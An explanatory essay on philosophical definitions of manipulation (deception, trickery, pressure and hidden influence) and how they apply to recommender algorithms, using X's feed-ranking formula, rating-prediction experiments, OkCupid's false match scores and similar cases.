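# Manipulation as dishonesty and concealment, and when recommender algorithms manipulate their users

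## What manipulation means and how a recommender works

Moral philosophers use "manipulation" to mean influence on a person that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. They disagree about what else it requires. Some hold that the manipulator has to trick the target into a mistake, others that pressure is enough, and others that the influence has to be hidden. They tested these definitions mostly on cases in which one person influences another. Recommender systems, the software that picks and orders the posts, videos or products a user sees, fit such cases poorly. They shape what billions of people look at, but they rarely assert anything and may have no intentions. Judging whether a recommender manipulates its users requires some understanding of both the concept and how the software works.

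### Between persuasion and coercion

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which Tonya plans to do Y and Irving wants her to do X. His reasons have failed to persuade her, and he is unwilling to use force. He can still exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, or nag her until she gives in. He can also make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his (gaslighting), or let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she does Y (emotional blackmail). People ordinarily call all of these manipulation, though the details can matter. If Y is seriously immoral, making Tonya feel guilty about it may be fair.

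If Irving had used only rational persuasion, he would have given Tonya reasons and let her weigh them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) follows the philosopher Allen Wood in defining coercion as reducing a person's acceptable choices to one. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint is reasoning well, but the robber has left them no other acceptable choice. On this view, manipulation interferes with how a person decides without changing their options.

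Emotional blackmail complicates this distinction between manipulation and coercion. It does change Tonya's options, since she can no longer do Y and keep the friendship, yet few people would call it coercion. One response is to treat the difference as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a medical example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King in which a doctor who cannot convince a patient to take a drug makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses. The patient, intimidated but unconvinced, agrees, though he could have held out and put up with some awkwardness. On a related account, pressure becomes coercion only when nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist it.

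Not everything in the middle region counts as manipulation. Gruesome pictures on a cigarette packet may give a smoker no new information and work only through emotion, but they are not obviously manipulative. Dressing up for a job interview isn't obviously manipulative either, even though one good suit is very weak evidence for the impression the candidate hopes to make. A theory therefore has to distinguish manipulative influences from others, which the encyclopedia entry calls the identification question. The evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong.

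The two answers constrain each other. If manipulation is all influence other than persuasion and coercion, and it is always wrong, then nobody may ever influence anyone except by argument or, possibly, by force. Wearing a suit to an interview would then be wrong, as would Irving's gaslighting. Hardly anyone accepts that, so the choice is between narrowing the definition and weakening the claim that manipulation is always wrong.

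Philosophers can mean three things when they say manipulation is wrong. It is absolutely wrong if no good it does could ever justify it. It is wrong pro tanto ("to that extent") if it always counts against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. It is wrong prima facie ("at first sight") if it is presumed wrong, but some circumstances cancel that presumption completely, so there is nothing left to outweigh.

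To separate these views, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns Tonya into a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving into an FBI interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. An absolutist has to condemn him. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, he may be justified on balance, but he should have used a non-manipulative method if one was available. If it is prima facie wrong and the presumption against it has lapsed, he had no reason even to look for one. Marcia Baron combines the last two positions. She holds that the presumption lapses in some settings, such as a feint in sport or a play that works on its audience's emotions, and that elsewhere the wrong is real but can be outweighed. The pro tanto view would also require a video service that used a manipulative trick to get its viewers to bed on time to use an honest method instead, if one worked.

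Wood objects to defining manipulation as wrongful influence because the definition assumes that manipulation is wrong without explaining why, much as calling a killing "murder" presupposes that the killing was wrong. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, apply the point to social media. If someone asks what is wrong with these platforms, the reply "they manipulate people" comes close, under this moralized definition, to saying that the platforms are wrong because they influence people wrongly. The reply sounds informative, but it gives a doubter no reason to accept the charge. The definition also fits poorly with cases of manipulation that we might applaud, such as Wood's politician who skilfully manipulates a heckler instead of having security throw him out. These objections still allow a definition that helps to explain why manipulation has a bad name, such as one based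 on deception, which we have separate reasons to dislike.

### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

Recommenders differ, but X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code to serve as an example. When a user opens the For You feed, the software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. The 2025 version of the code gathered about 1,700, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). It then filters out posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that come from accounts the user has blocked.

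A model then predicts, for each remaining post, how likely this user is to respond to it in various ways. X (2026), in the documentation for its current feed, lists fifteen such responses. Among them are liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, marking it "not interested" and reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the response)

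X gives positive weights to responses it counts as good signs and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. The system then adjusts some scores, for example by lowering those of posts by an author who appears repeatedly, sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list.

In an invented example, a system has three posts it could show a user called Ana, and it predicts only three responses: a click, a reply and a tap on "see less". The weights are 1 for a click, 10 for a reply and −5 for "see less". One post is a stranger's jibe at a politician Ana supports. If the predicted probabilities are 0.25 for a click, 0.12 for a reply and 0.08 for "see less", the post scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.12 × 10 − 0.08 × 5 = 1.05.

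| Post | P(click) | P(reply) | P("see less") | Score, reply weight 10 | Score, reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer on a new rent law | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Cousin's holiday photos | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Stranger's political jibe | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1.05 | −0.03 |

With the reply weight at 10, Ana sees the jibe first, then the photos, then the explainer. Lowering that weight to 1 reverses the order. So does keeping it at 10 and changing the "see less" weight from −5 to −25, which gives the explainer a score of 0.25, the photos 0.20 and the jibe −0.55. Ana and the predictions about her are the same in all three cases.

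Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rightly distinguish between predicting Ana's responses, which a model can do more or less accurately, and setting the weights, which is the platform's judgement about how much each response is worth. X's 2023 formula gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the reply to 5. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, platforms adjust their ranking weights frequently.

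The weights may be less powerful in practice than they look in the example of three posts. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election. They found that new weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility sources, and some widened it. They explain that because the formula adds up the expected responses, enough expected likes can always make up for missing replies, whatever the weights. The gap did narrow under a rule that held a post back until the model expected it to draw enough replies or quotations, which take more effort than a like. Because this is a simulation, it shows how the formula behaves under the assumptions built into it, not what X's users would do.

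Outsiders can check only part of this. Bekavac and Mayer found thirteen places where X's 2025 code depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release, and the parts that control filtering and ranking were among the hardest to inspect. We can learn what kind of calculation a platform performs from its published formula, but not which numbers it currently uses.

### What users do and what they say they want

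Suppose Ana sees the list and replies furiously to the jibe. The system logs her reply and adds it to the history the model uses to make its next predictions about her. When engineers retrain the model, it learns from her behaviour and that of millions of others. Engagement of this kind (clicks, replies, watch time, return visits) is plentiful and easy to record. But no one can tell just from the record of a reply whether Ana was glad to have seen the post.

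People can act against what they say they want even when no algorithm is involved. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk admit that one of them installed screen-time warnings and happily clicks them away, while the other deleted email from a phone and keeps logging in through the browser. Both have a second-order preference, a preference about their own preferences or behaviour, and both act against it. A recommender that learns only from their behaviour will learn their habits but not this preference.

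Some evidence suggests that the gap appears in real feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users on a standard scale of nineteen values, including humility and hedonism, and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into the For You feed if they conflicted with a user's values than if they matched them. The researchers explain that people often engage with posts that anger them, and the platform treats this engagement as a sign that they want to see more.

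That finding needs careful handling, because a questionnaire about humility and hedonism does not measure what people want from a feed. A person who values tradition may sincerely want to read its critics. People can also flatter themselves in surveys, so the stated answer is not automatically the truer one. Still, a platform could collect such answers and use them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 participants in which users set weights on the values they wanted posts to express. The resulting feeds differed substantially from the ones based on engagement. Carroll and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, in which Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. They add that some of the answers would conflict directly with the platform's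 own interests.

Every feed has to have some order, and any order will influence people, so influence alone does not make a ranking manipulative, but a particular ranking may still be. A platform might defend its ranking by saying that some influence is unavoidable. Defenders of nudges (small design choices that steer people without forcing them) make the same argument about the cafeteria manager, who has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into one another, but this does not make it acceptable for a man to shove a rival for a job out the door just as it closes.

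### Four components of the charge

Whether a recommender's ranking counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues reviewed existing definitions with AI systems in mind and found that they vary along the axes of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, but did not propose one of their own.

A recommender has an incentive to influence its user if changing what she believes, wants or does would raise the reward it receives in training. The heavy weight on replies explains why Ana saw the jibe first, but it does not show that the recommender has an incentive to make her more quarrelsome. Whether it does depends on whether training rewards it for what she does next month as well as for her response to today's list. A system can also have an incentive and never act on it, for example because it had too little data or capacity.

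Carroll and colleagues say a recommender has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its influence on the user serves its objective. They use this definition to separate a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a system that finds an effective trick once while trying out posts at random. They make no claim about machine minds, and they insist that designers remain responsible for what they build.

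Covertness is the degree to which the user is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Ana presumably knows that software ordered her feed, but she is less likely to know how much a reply counts in that ordering. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness, because a person who notices an influence has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. Irving's nagging doesn't fit this division, because Tonya almost certainly notices it and doesn't welcome it, but she is still free to do Y.

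A recommender harms a user if its influence leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. A change in the user is not enough to show harm, since a good news feed changes its readers by informing them. Whether there is harm also depends on which alternative we compare the recommender with. Ana might otherwise have had a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no feed at all, and she might have fared differently under each.

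## Manipulation as deception

Lies and tricks are among the most familiar ways of manipulating people, and several philosophers define manipulation in terms of them. These philosophers disagree about how much to count as dishonest. The narrowest definition covers only deception, while broader ones also cover bad arguments, unwarranted emotions and misdirected attention.

### From false beliefs to faulty feelings

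The political theorist Robert Goodin gave the narrowest definition in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), where influence is manipulative if it is both deceptive and contrary to the "putative will" of the person influenced. Noggle explains in *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) that a person's putative will is what they would have decided without the interference. A candidate who hides his plan to support an unpopular policy therefore manipulates the voters who would have rejected him had they known.

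Noggle doubts that all manipulation is deceptive. A television advertisement from the 1964 US presidential campaign showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voice hinted that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite it as a textbook case of political manipulation, but Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. Goodin could reply that the hint was deceptive if the makers did not believe it, but that reply would not apply to an advertisement that frightened viewers just as much without hinting at anything.

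Claudia Mills (1995) shifted the focus from false beliefs to bad reasons. On her account, a manipulator knowingly presents bad reasons as good ones, or faulty arguments as sound ones. For example, a salesman may truthfully tell a buyer that a car is the most popular in its class, knowing that it doesn't suit her needs. He has said nothing false, but he has passed off the car's popularity as a good reason for her to buy it.

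In the workshop draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill also finds Mills's definition too narrow. She imagines a homeowner who bakes cookies before an open house because the smell will make visitors more inclined to make an offer. Barnhill counts this as manipulation, even though the homeowner hasn't offered anyone a reason, good or bad.

Robert Noggle's 1996 paper *Manipulative Actions* gives an account of manipulation that can cover the cookies. Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator can move away from their ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, desires should match what we think we have reason to do, and emotions should draw our attention to what matters most. A person acts manipulatively by trying to make someone fall short of these ideals. Philosophers now call this the trickery account, and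 deception is the special case in which the faulty state is a false belief. The visitors fall short because a pleasant smell on one afternoon is a poor motive for buying a house. Barnhill points out that a bakery can put the same cookies in its window without manipulating anyone, since the smell of a cookie is a good motive for buying one.

This also explains why appeals to emotion need not be manipulative. In Noggle's example, someone describes starving children vividly so that a listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. He calls this non-rational counselling, because it moves the listener towards the ideal. By the same reasoning, gruesome pictures on cigarette packets are not manipulative if they leave smokers about as frightened as the danger warrants.

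Barnhill accepts most of this but thinks it covers too much. In one of her fictional cases, the political adviser Karl Rove tells President George W. Bush that decisions that look tough, such as invading Iraq, will get him re-elected. Bush wants to be re-elected and goes along. Rove knows this is a terrible motive for starting a war, so he has made Bush fall short of an ideal that Rove recognises. But Barnhill thinks Rove has only given advice. Under her amended 2014 definition, the manipulator must make the target fall short in a way that is typically not in the target's self-interest, or is unlikely to be in the present context.

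Barnhill says "typically" because manipulation can benefit its target. When a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine, the medicine helps him, but being easily swayed by flirtation usually isn't in a person's interest. The draft also excludes plain lies, which she considers a separate wrong. She admits the exclusion may look ad hoc, and Noggle disagrees with it.

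### Whose standard decides

All these definitions except Goodin's need a standard for what counts as a bad reason or a faulty state. Noggle's 1996 paper uses the manipulator's own standard. He doubted that there is an objective answer to whether an occasion calls for anger or only annoyance. He also thought that under the target's standard, people who didn't know what their targets believed could never tell whether they were manipulating them. His choice preserves a parallel with lying, since on his view a liar says what he believes to be false, even if it happens to be true.

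Noggle gives the example of a racist who stirs up racial fear in someone else and sincerely believes that the fear is justified. Noggle accepts that the racist is not acting manipulatively, because he believes he is only helping his listener to see a danger. Jason Hanna (2015) thinks that whether someone manipulates should depend on the facts rather than on that person's own standard. On Hanna's view, the racist manipulates his listener because the fear is unwarranted.

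Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, illustrates this point with a character called Egon, who is convinced that the ideal state for other people is whatever best serves him. When he lies and plays on people's emotions, he isn't moving them away from what he considers their ideal, so by his own standard he isn't manipulating them. If sympathy briefly moves him to be honest with someone against his own interests, he believes he is leading that person astray, so his honesty counts as manipulation. Werner concludes that the more self-serving a person's idea of what is good for others, the less likely that person is to count as a manipulator under Noggle's definition, which is the reverse of what we would expect.

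The factual standard has its own problem, because someone who sincerely persuades another person of something false could count as a manipulator even if both had thought hard about it. In 2018 Noggle suggested using the manipulator's standard to decide whether a person is guilty of acting manipulatively and an objective one to decide public policy. Werner worries that this would split the concept in two without explaining how the halves are related. Even so, the division suits the regulation of large companies, since a regulator deciding whether to allow a design has little reason to care what its engineers sincerely believed.

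### Misleading with the truth

Suppose a man wants to keep his brother off a flight he knows is safe, so he lists real plane crashes with their dates and death tolls. If the brother concludes that the flight is dangerous, as the man intended, the man has deceived him, even though everything he said was true. The list misleads because it leaves out the millions of flights that landed safely.

The brother might instead know the statistics and judge the risk accurately, but be unable to think about anything except the crashes. He has no false belief, so he isn't deceived. On Noggle's account he has still been tricked, because he is paying too much attention to something that matters little to his decision, and his fear is out of proportion to the danger.

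A speaker can also mislead by implication. Barnhill repeats Goodin's example of the United States renaming its War Department the Department of Defense. Defense implies a threat, so people who adopt the name also accept that someone is threatening the country, perhaps without asking whether this is true. Advertisers can mislead without making any statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions critics who object that the Marlboro man linked vitality with a product that causes lung cancer.

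In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a politician who wins office by giving voters good arguments for protecting the environment, though she doesn't care about it. The voters accept a true conclusion on sound grounds, so Klenk thinks they have met every ideal for belief and that the trickery account wrongly implies that she didn't manipulate them. He anticipates the reply that the voters broke a norm against acting on insincere influence, and objects that this nearly defines manipulation as getting people to break a norm against being manipulated. A simpler reply is that if the politician wanted voters to think she cared, she gave them a false belief about herself, and a definition based on deception can count that as manipulation.

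### Nagging and weakness of will

The main objection to the trickery account is that some manipulation seems to involve no trick. Klenk imagines Taylor, who needs a cheap room in an expensive city and ends up in a fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily. Taylor hates drinking but joins in to keep his place. He may be right about what would happen if he refused, and reasonable to worry about losing the room. A parent whose child nags for ice cream doesn't misunderstand the situation either. Noggle himself accepts that nagging and peer pressure don't seem to involve deception.

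One answer, that manipulation comes in two kinds, trickery and pressure, covers the cases but doesn't explain why we use one word for both. Noggle's *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) proposes a common element, which he developed in his book *Manipulation* (2025) as the Mistake Account. He argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, that is, against their own better judgement out of weakness of will. The parent thinks the child shouldn't have ice cream before dinner, gets worn down, and buys it anyway. A weak-willed choice is a mistake, just as a false belief is, so Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake.

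The reply works well for the parent who gives in and regrets it, but less well for Taylor. If he would rather drink than lose the group's approval, joining in may be his best choice, and he makes it knowingly. Even the parent may reasonably decide that an hour of quiet is worth the price of an ice cream. Noggle could say that these people have accepted a disadvantage imposed by someone else and have not been manipulated, but peer pressure and nagging were the cases he set out to explain. His account seems to explain some manipulative pressure, but probably not the kind that it is sensible to give in to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Shlomo Cohen has questioned the claim about weakness of will, and he and Noggle have continued the argument in the Journal of Practical Ethics.

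The reply also weakens the connection between manipulation and dishonesty. Someone who meant to stop watching videos at eleven but is still watching at one in the morning may know exactly what time it is and how tired she will be. If a video service encouraged her to keep watching, that could count as manipulation under the Mistake Account even if the service had not deceived her about anything.

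### What a ranked list asserts

The order of a list of posts or products makes a claim when people know from a label or a well-known purpose how to read it, but not on its own. A hotel site that sorts rooms under "lowest price first" claims that the second room costs at least as much as the first. "Most read today" is a claim about numbers of readers. "Recommended for you" is much vaguer, and like "Department of Defense" it works partly by presupposition, since it suggests that the selection serves the user's tastes or interests without saying how.

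A predicted rating is a more definite claim. When a film site tells a user that she would give a film 4.5 stars, she can reasonably assume this is the site's honest estimate. If the system actually calculated 3 and the operator knowingly displays 4.5, the operator has deceived her.

Dan Cosley and colleagues tested the effect of such false numbers in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), when star predictions were a common feature of recommenders. They asked users of the film site MovieLens to re-rate films they had already rated, and showed some of the films with a supposed prediction one star above or below the user's original rating. The new ratings tended to move towards the altered number. The false predictions didn't go entirely unnoticed, because users were less satisfied with a system that gave them.

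Some of those users may have forgotten what they thought of an old film and used the number as a reminder. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, avoided this problem by asking people to rate a television programme immediately after they watched it. In their first experiment, some participants saw an invented prediction of 4.5 stars out of 5 before watching, and others saw 1.5. Those who saw the higher number tended to rate the programme higher. The effect depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, so they were apparently treating the number as information and not just adjusting their ratings towards any number they saw.

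The same researchers calculated real predictions and raised or lowered them by 1.5 stars, with similar results. In a third experiment, they used jokes and altered the predictions in half-star steps, and participants' ratings moved roughly in proportion. In a 2018 study of digital songs, they found that altered recommendations also changed how much people were willing to pay. These experiments support Cosley's finding with better controls, though they took place in laboratories and measured reactions to single items, not lasting changes in taste.

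Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, found a related effect on a working news site. In an experiment on about 100,000 reader comments, they gave a random selection a single false up-vote as soon as each was posted. The next reader was 32 per cent more likely to up-vote such a comment, and its final score was on average 25 per cent higher. Other comments received a false down-vote, but readers tended to correct it, so it had no comparable lasting effect.

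The dating site OkCupid tested false match scores on its members, and its co-founder Christian Rudder described the test in a 2014 blog post titled *We Experiment On Human Beings!*. The site calculated a match percentage for each pair of members from their answers to questions. In the test, it told pairs with a real score of 30 per cent that their score was 90 per cent. These pairs sent each other more first messages than pairs who saw the true score. The site also counted how often a first message led to a conversation, which it defined as an exchange of four messages.

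| Real match score | Score the members saw | First messages that led to a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 30% | 90% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% |

Rudder wrote that the site told members their correct scores afterwards. These figures come from a company blog post that was not peer-reviewed, so they are weaker evidence of the size of the effect than the laboratory experiments, but they are strong evidence of what OkCupid did. Its staff knew that the score was 30 and displayed 90 to see whether people would believe it. This is deception by any definition, and it also meets Goodin's condition about putative will for members who wrote to people they would otherwise have ignored. Of the four philosophers, only Barnhill might hesitate to call it manipulation, because she treats a plain lie as a different wrong in her draft.

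If a false 4.5 raises someone's opinion of a programme, a sincere 4.5 may well do the same. The altered number is deceptive because the person displaying it knows it is false. A sincere prediction that turns out to be badly wrong is only an error by the operator's standard, even if it leaves the user with the same false belief.

### Selling a place in the list

A website can also deceive people by selling places in a ranking that it presents as a judgement of quality. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that LendEDU, a site that compares student loans and other financial products, had told users that its rankings were objective while selling higher positions to companies. LendEDU settled the case. Even if every lender in such a table is real and every interest rate is correct, the order deceives readers, who take it as the site's opinion of the lenders when it partly reflects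 what the lenders paid.

Labels, which the law requires in some places, can prevent this only if readers understand them. For *Advertising Disclosures* (2012), Benjamin Edelman and Duncan Gilchrist changed the labels on search advertisements for a random group of users. Those who saw "paid advertisements" clicked on 25 per cent fewer of them than those who saw "sponsored links", and 27 per cent fewer than those who saw "ads". The simplest explanation is that some people hadn't realised the results were paid for. But the blunter label may also have put off some people who already knew, so deception may not account for the whole difference.

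Many rankings fall between an open advertisement and a secretly sold position. A travel site might sort hotels under "our picks" using guest reviews, price and the commission each hotel pays. Few guests would feel deceived if commission only broke ties, but if it regularly lifts mediocre hotels to the top, the site is relying on guests to misunderstand "picks". No fixed weight on commission separates these cases, but we can ask whether the site would lose bookings by explaining how it ranks hotels, and whether its managers know this.

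### Why engagement ranking mostly escapes

Ana's feed ranked the jibe at a politician she supports above the explainer on the new rent law because its formula weighted replies heavily. The jibe was a genuine post, and nobody told her that it was important. She may come to believe, perhaps falsely, that most people despise her politician, but nobody chose the post to make her believe it. The man who listed plane crashes needed his brother to overestimate the danger, whereas a reply from a well-informed Ana would have served the platform's purpose just as well.

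The platform would still deceive Ana about the ranking itself if it told her that the feed showed what mattered most to her while its staff knew that it didn't. X publishes the responses that its system predicts, so a careful reader of its documentation would not be misled about the basic method. Vague labels are harder to judge. *Manipulation and Influence* (Dunstan, 2023) extends the trickery account to what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, meaning talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A company that calls its feed "For You" because the phrase sounds friendly, without asking whether it is accurate, fits this description better than a definition of lying.

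Noggle's norm about attention gives critics a better argument. If Ana rents her home, the new law probably deserves more of her attention than the jibe does. Suppose the platform's staff agree, but put the jibe first because it will hold her attention. They have then pulled her attention away from where they think it belongs, which comes close to trickery as Noggle defined it in 1996. Klenk notes that the trickery account does not settle whether a manipulator has to aim at the fault itself or only at a state that happens to be faulty. The staff want Ana's attention and may not care whether it is misplaced.

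They might also sincerely believe that replies reveal what Ana values, and a company that earns money from replies has a strong motive to believe this. They would then be innocent by their own standard, and the company would resemble Egon, though in a milder form. Judging the ranking by the facts would remove this excuse, but someone would then have to decide what Ana ought to pay attention to. That is much harder to establish than whether OkCupid displayed 90 when it had calculated 30.

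## Manipulation as hidden influence

Ana may have no false beliefs about her feed and still have little idea how it affects her. Some philosophers think this kind of ignorance distinguishes manipulation from other kinds of influence. They define manipulation as hidden influence and treat deception as one of several ways to hide it.

The political theorist Alan Ware proposed an early version of this view in 1981. On his account, A manipulates B only if B doesn't know or doesn't understand how A affects his choices. For Alan Strudler (2005), the ignorance also has to explain why the influence works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that someone manipulates a person if they change the person's behaviour through a chain of events that succeeds "only because the person is unaware of that chain".

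A person can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Suppose Ana has no idea that X's formula gives replies a large weight, but would have replied to the jibe just as furiously if she had known. She meets Ware's condition, because she doesn't understand how the platform affects what she does, but not Strudler's, because her ignorance made no difference. Ware's account doesn't yet imply that X manipulated her, since he offered his condition as one requirement among others.

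The most influential version comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides. An influence is covert if its target isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The second requirement excludes many influences that people miss only through inattention. For example, a shopper who buys a loaf without thinking about the smell of the bakery would probably recognise its effect if she asked herself why she went in.

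The vulnerabilities include biases that nearly everyone shares, such as giving too much weight to the first number we hear, and weaknesses specific to one person, such as a debt or a particular fear. In a longer article from the same year, *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World*, the same three philosophers treat concealment as the only strictly necessary feature. In their view, a manipulator conceals an influence by exploiting a vulnerability, and precise targeting makes the manipulation more worrying.

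### What concealment takes away

Suppose a man loves martinis but has good reason not to drink. His friends parade the finest martinis in front of him and he gives in. Susser and colleagues say these friends have not manipulated him, because he knew what they were doing and could weigh it against everything else. In a second case, he plans an evening of drinking, though he agrees he ought to skip it. Other friends know he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He reads the articles and stays sober, unaware that his friends planned it. Susser and colleagues say these friends have manipulated him, even though he did what he thought best.

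Noggle's trickery account implies the opposite in both cases. The first group of friends tried to give the man a desire he had no good reason to act on, while the second group moved him towards a better decision. Susser and colleagues use the two cases to argue that manipulation depends on whether people are aware of the influence, not on whether they end up with worse beliefs or desires.

Susser and colleagues connect awareness to autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices for reasons one can endorse. Outside influences affect everyone's decisions, but if we know that someone is trying to get us to do something, we can take that into account, and the decision remains ours. A person who doesn't know is less able to deliberate competently, and may later find that they acted for somebody else's reasons. This is a harm even if the decision turns out well. They quote the philosopher T.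 M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture and pictures even though a decorator might do it better. A viewer could feel the same way about deciding when to stop watching videos, even if the video service would have chosen a more sensible time.

The second martini case doesn't show this very clearly. The man already cared about his weight, so when he learns of the plan he may be annoyed with his friends and still stand by his decision. Concealment does more damage in another example from Susser and colleagues. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that, according to a leaked Facebook document, the company could tell when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook called the report misleading and denied that it offered tools to target advertisements based on such feelings. If an advertiser had targeted a girl this way and she had bought something,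 she would not have known why the advertisement reached her at that moment, and could not have allowed for it. Susser and colleagues have no doubt that this practice would be manipulative, whether or not Facebook engaged in it.

### Five things a platform may hide

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped originate the idea of nudging, doubts that we can define manipulation as hidden influence, because it is unclear what someone has to reveal for an influence to be open. If a government puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? The problem is worse for a platform, which can hide at least five things.

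| What the platform may hide | Example | What a user might wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| That it selects posts at all | A feed leaves out some of her friends' posts | Her friends have been quiet |
| Which signals it uses | A pause over a photo counts as interest | Only likes and replies count |
| What it optimises for | A "For You" feed favours posts that draw replies | It favours posts that she will be glad to have seen |
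| Who intervened by hand | Staff push a chosen video | The video spread because viewers liked it |
| Which weakness it exploits | An advertisement arrives when she feels low | The timing is a coincidence |

Susser and colleagues answer Sunstein by pointing out that people act on reliable assumptions. A smoker can roughly guess that health officials require the picture to get people to quit by informing and disgusting them. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the pictures, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, the influence would be covert, even though every smoker had seen the picture and felt its effect.

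This suggests asking, for each item in the table, whether learning it would overturn an assumption the user reasonably relied on. Ana needs to know more than that software selects her posts, but she doesn't need the exact weights. Learning that a reply counts for 13.5 instead of 5 would hardly change her idea of what the feed is for, but learning that an employee had put a post there as a favour probably would.

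The platform's optimisation target is harder to classify, because users start from different assumptions. A user who already assumes that the company wants to keep her scrolling will learn little from the reply weight, but one who believed that "For You" meant posts chosen for her benefit may feel fooled. The same ranking can therefore be covert for one user and open for another. A regulator who adopted this test would have to decide what an ordinary user assumes.

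Even in simple cases, it can be hard to say whether the weakness is hidden. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating the customers, because the arrangement is meant to work outside their awareness and relies on a bias. But customers can see the food and know that somebody arranged it. The only thing they may not know is that people tend to take what is nearest. If a rough understanding is enough to show that the cigarette picture isn't manipulative, then whether the manager is manipulating customers seems to depend on how many of them know how shops arrange their shelves.

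Susser and colleagues apply their account to methods Uber has used to keep its drivers working. They judge maps that mixed current demand for rides with predicted demand to be manipulative, because drivers could not tell which they were looking at. They do not think it is manipulative for the app to line up the next ride before the current one ends, because the driver may feel pressured but can see exactly what is happening. They also do not count as manipulative the messages telling drivers who tried to log off that they were, say, $10 short of earning $330. Such messages would become manipulative if Uber secretly matched the target to bills that a driver had coming due.

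By the same reasoning, a video service that starts the next episode automatically would not be manipulating viewers, since they can see it happen. This may seem too lenient to people who have watched more episodes than they intended. Susser and colleagues can reply that a practice may be objectionable without being manipulative, and that autoplay would be manipulative if the service used signs of tiredness to time the next episode.

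### Manipulation in plain sight

Many critics think people can manipulate others openly. Barnhill describes a father, Mike, who thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing this will make her feel extremely guilty, and she cancels her trip. Moti Gorin imagines an employee who wants a promotion and sets out to make his rival, a recovering alcoholic, relapse. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and doesn't hide his reasons.

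Klenk adds online cases in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts. Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter are trying to provoke her, and believes that the algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion. She still becomes more resentful of the left and the media.

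Susser and colleagues have two replies. In the longer article, they argue that if Gorin's alcoholic cannot resist, her colleague has coerced her, and if she can resist but doesn't, she has only acted on bad reasons. Neither description seems right. Her colleague hasn't threatened her or removed any of her options, and the second description leaves out that he was working to make her act on bad reasons. In the shorter article, they suspect that people who openly tempt others or make them feel guilty are usually trying to hide it and failing. This could be true of Mike, but the alcoholic's colleague isn't trying to hide anything.

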